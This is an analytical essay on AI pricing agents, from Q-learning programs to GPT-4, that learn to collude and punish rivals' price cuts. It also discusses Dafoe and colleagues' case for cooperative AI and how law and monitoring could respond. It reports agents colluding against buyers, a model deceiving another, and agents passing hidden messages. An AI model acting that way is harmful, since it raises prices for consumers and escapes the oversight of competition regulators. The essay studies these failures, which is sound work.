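In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed harm to people outside the cooperating group among the downsides of their own research programme. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trade with one another, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep prices low. A country that becomes more united can become more dangerous to its rivals. Some competition is valuable because it rewards effort, reveals private information and directs resources to those who can use them best, so societies forbid students from sharing answers in an exam and firms from coordinating their prices.

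Another downside is that the skills an agent needs for cooperation also help it coerce others. An agent that understands what its co-player wants also knows what the co-player fears losing. One that can make an honest message believable may be able to do the same for a lie. If an agent can commit to cooperating whenever its co-player does, it can probably also commit to defecting until the co-player meets its demands. An agent that can shape how its co-player learns can use that ability to encourage cooperation or to extort.

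Developers can't simply remove agents' ability to coerce, because cooperation often depends on it. Tit-for-tat works by punishing defection, and a contract is useful because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues also suspect that competition between groups is one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them. They cite biological and cultural evolution, where rivalry plausibly led to larger cooperating groups. Agents trained this way would learn to defeat other groups as well as to cooperate within their own.

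### Pricing programs that learned to collude

The best-known experimental evidence of collusion between learning programs comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single round, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs chose from 15 prices covering slightly more than this range and remembered only the previous round's prices. They chose at random at first and gradually relied more on what they had learned. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

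Their score is the share of the possible gain from cooperation, $G$, counting only the firms as agents. It is 0 if the firms earn the profits of the one-round equilibrium and 1 if they earn monopoly profits, so a high score is good for the firms and bad for their customers. The average score was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how the programs learned and explored. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 0.85 for two firms, 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four.

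High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and optimized only for the current round's profit. Such programs can't retaliate against each other, so their high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn.

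Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether threats were keeping prices up. Programs without memory priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the score fell to 0.16, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that.

They also forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by dropping to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent. The programs had learned, without being instructed to, to punish undercutting and then raise their prices again.

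It is less clear whether this could happen in a real market. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average, which is 97 years if firms change their prices every hour, or about 19 months if they do so every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale an open question.

In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the trained programs left a competitor little to exploit, although critics also argue that such programs are easy to exploit. A firm could usually have gained less than 0.5 per cent by switching to the best possible response. The experiments did not test what a clever rival could do while the programs were still learning.

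Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Many of the stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets where stations had competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence of collusion. The higher margins are consistent with what the simulated programs did, but they don't show whether the stations' software punished price cuts.

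### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

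Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One included an instruction to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended up above the competitive price of 1.47 with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the prompt about sales and were substantially higher with the one about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues retested the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the firms captured about 43 per cent of the possible gain from collusion.

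To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The plans also influenced prices. When they returned to earlier points in finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with ones for avoiding price wars, prices rose. When the new plans were for undercutting, prices fell by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup.

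It is debatable whether this is collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the subject of the experiment as "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning prices above the competitive level that algorithms produce without human design. Calvano and colleagues also require that the agents reward high prices and punish low ones. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to follow a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, as they would if they were punishing it. Forcing a price cut and observing the response would give stronger evidence.

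Some of their results are better explained by a habit of avoiding price wars than by careful calculation. When they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed, although a calculating seller that cared less about the future would have less reason to fear retaliation and so more reason to cut its price. When an agent with the profitability prompt competed with one that had the sales prompt, the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. A firm that used the profitability prompt could therefore have gained by changing it, although both firms earned more than they would have under full competition.

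These experiments used a simple market, and all the runs had the same length, but other experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to this market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 Andon Labs experiment in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

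Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but they don't present evidence that any of these tools collude.

### Independent learners that do cooperate

Calvano and colleagues' programs are independent learners, but they learned to reciprocate, which independent learners usually fail to do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program had its own table of values, whereas both players shared one in Bertrand and colleagues' proof that Q-learners can come to cooperate.

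The payoffs explain only part of the difference. Grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price in this market with a discount factor above about 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The range of prices probably helps too. A program can try a slightly higher price and lose little if its rival doesn't follow, whereas a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets −3. The programs also had hundreds of thousands of rounds against the same rival, whose prices they could always see.

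These results don't refute Yang and colleagues' claim that separate training *often* leads to bad outcomes for the agents, but they rule out the stronger claim that independent learners can't cooperate without help. They also show that a failure to cooperate isn't always a problem to solve. In a market, buyers benefit when sellers' agents remain stuck in mutual defection.

These programs learned to collude without any of the methods researchers have designed for cooperation, so abandoning research on Cooperative AI wouldn't prevent collusion. However, slow learning is one of the main obstacles to collusion between programs like these, and a method that teaches agents to reciprocate quickly could remove that obstacle.

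### Favouring cooperation over coercion

Dafoe and colleagues reply that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. They offer three arguments:

- Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the benefits will often outweigh the harm.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, as when two chess players both improve. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
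- In biology and history, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. In the two-seller example, the side effect is four times the size of the benefit. Coercive skills cancel out only if both sides have them to a similar degree, and in Project Deal the stronger model got better prices than the weaker one. Dafoe and colleagues admit that the argument works best for coercion that merely transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence and cite nuclear weapons, but one case in which deterrence has held so far is weak evidence. The historical argument is ambiguous because many large states grew by conquest.

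The case for sharing the skills widely is stronger if the people who would otherwise be left out get them too. In the two-seller example, the buyers would lose 8 from the high price and each seller would gain only 1. If the buyers jointly paid each seller 1.5 to keep charging 2, they would lose 3 instead of 8, and each seller would earn 6.5 instead of 6. But each buyer would rather let the other nine pay, so the buyers face a social dilemma of their own. Agents that helped the buyers organise could reduce the harm, though the sellers would still profit from their ability to collude.

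Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that researchers prioritise tools that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is non-binding communication, since an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed. They propose favouring commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, over those that one party makes alone. They also ask for tests of how readily an agent deceives or threatens others.

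These are untested proposals and open questions. The option to ignore a message protects only an agent that can tell when to use it. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, a smaller model deceived a larger one about the rules of the game. A contract protects its parties from threats better than a one-sided commitment does, because every party must consent to it. Neither tool protects outsiders. A price-fixing agreement is a contract that every party consents to, and buyers can't stop it by ignoring the sellers' messages.

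### Law and monitoring

Outsiders therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the agents' consent. Competition law provides some, but authorities typically act against explicit agreements between firms. Programs that reach high prices without communicating may not have made any agreement, and the firms using them may not know what strategy the programs have learned. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no. A cautious seller could rely on such an answer and still unknowingly charge collusive prices.

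Enforcers can respond by holding firms responsible for their software. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official who oversees criminal enforcement, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Regulating prompts would be harder. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that did not mention collusion, and the difference in wording still had a large effect on prices.

In the two-seller example, an expected fine of more than 1 per round would outweigh each seller's gain from the high price. But a collusive price is hard to tell from one that reflects high costs. Software is easier to test than human managers because an investigator with access to it can run it again. The investigator could force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it, as Calvano and colleagues did, or change an agent's written plans, as Fish and colleagues did. Both methods worked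 in simulations where the researchers controlled every agent. To use them on real firms, an authority would need legal access to the software of competing firms and a realistic model of their market.

There is some evidence that changing the market or the learning process can also reduce collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Cartea and colleagues (2022) in which restricting sellers to more widely spaced prices could make collusion harder. Abada and Lambin (2023) reduced collusion by intervening while the programs were learning. Brero and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to help a marketplace decide which seller's offer to display most prominently, in a way that avoided collusion. All three studied narrow economic settings, and Hammond and colleagues see a pressing need for more general methods. Limits on prices, for example, would not stop agents from passing each other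 hidden messages.
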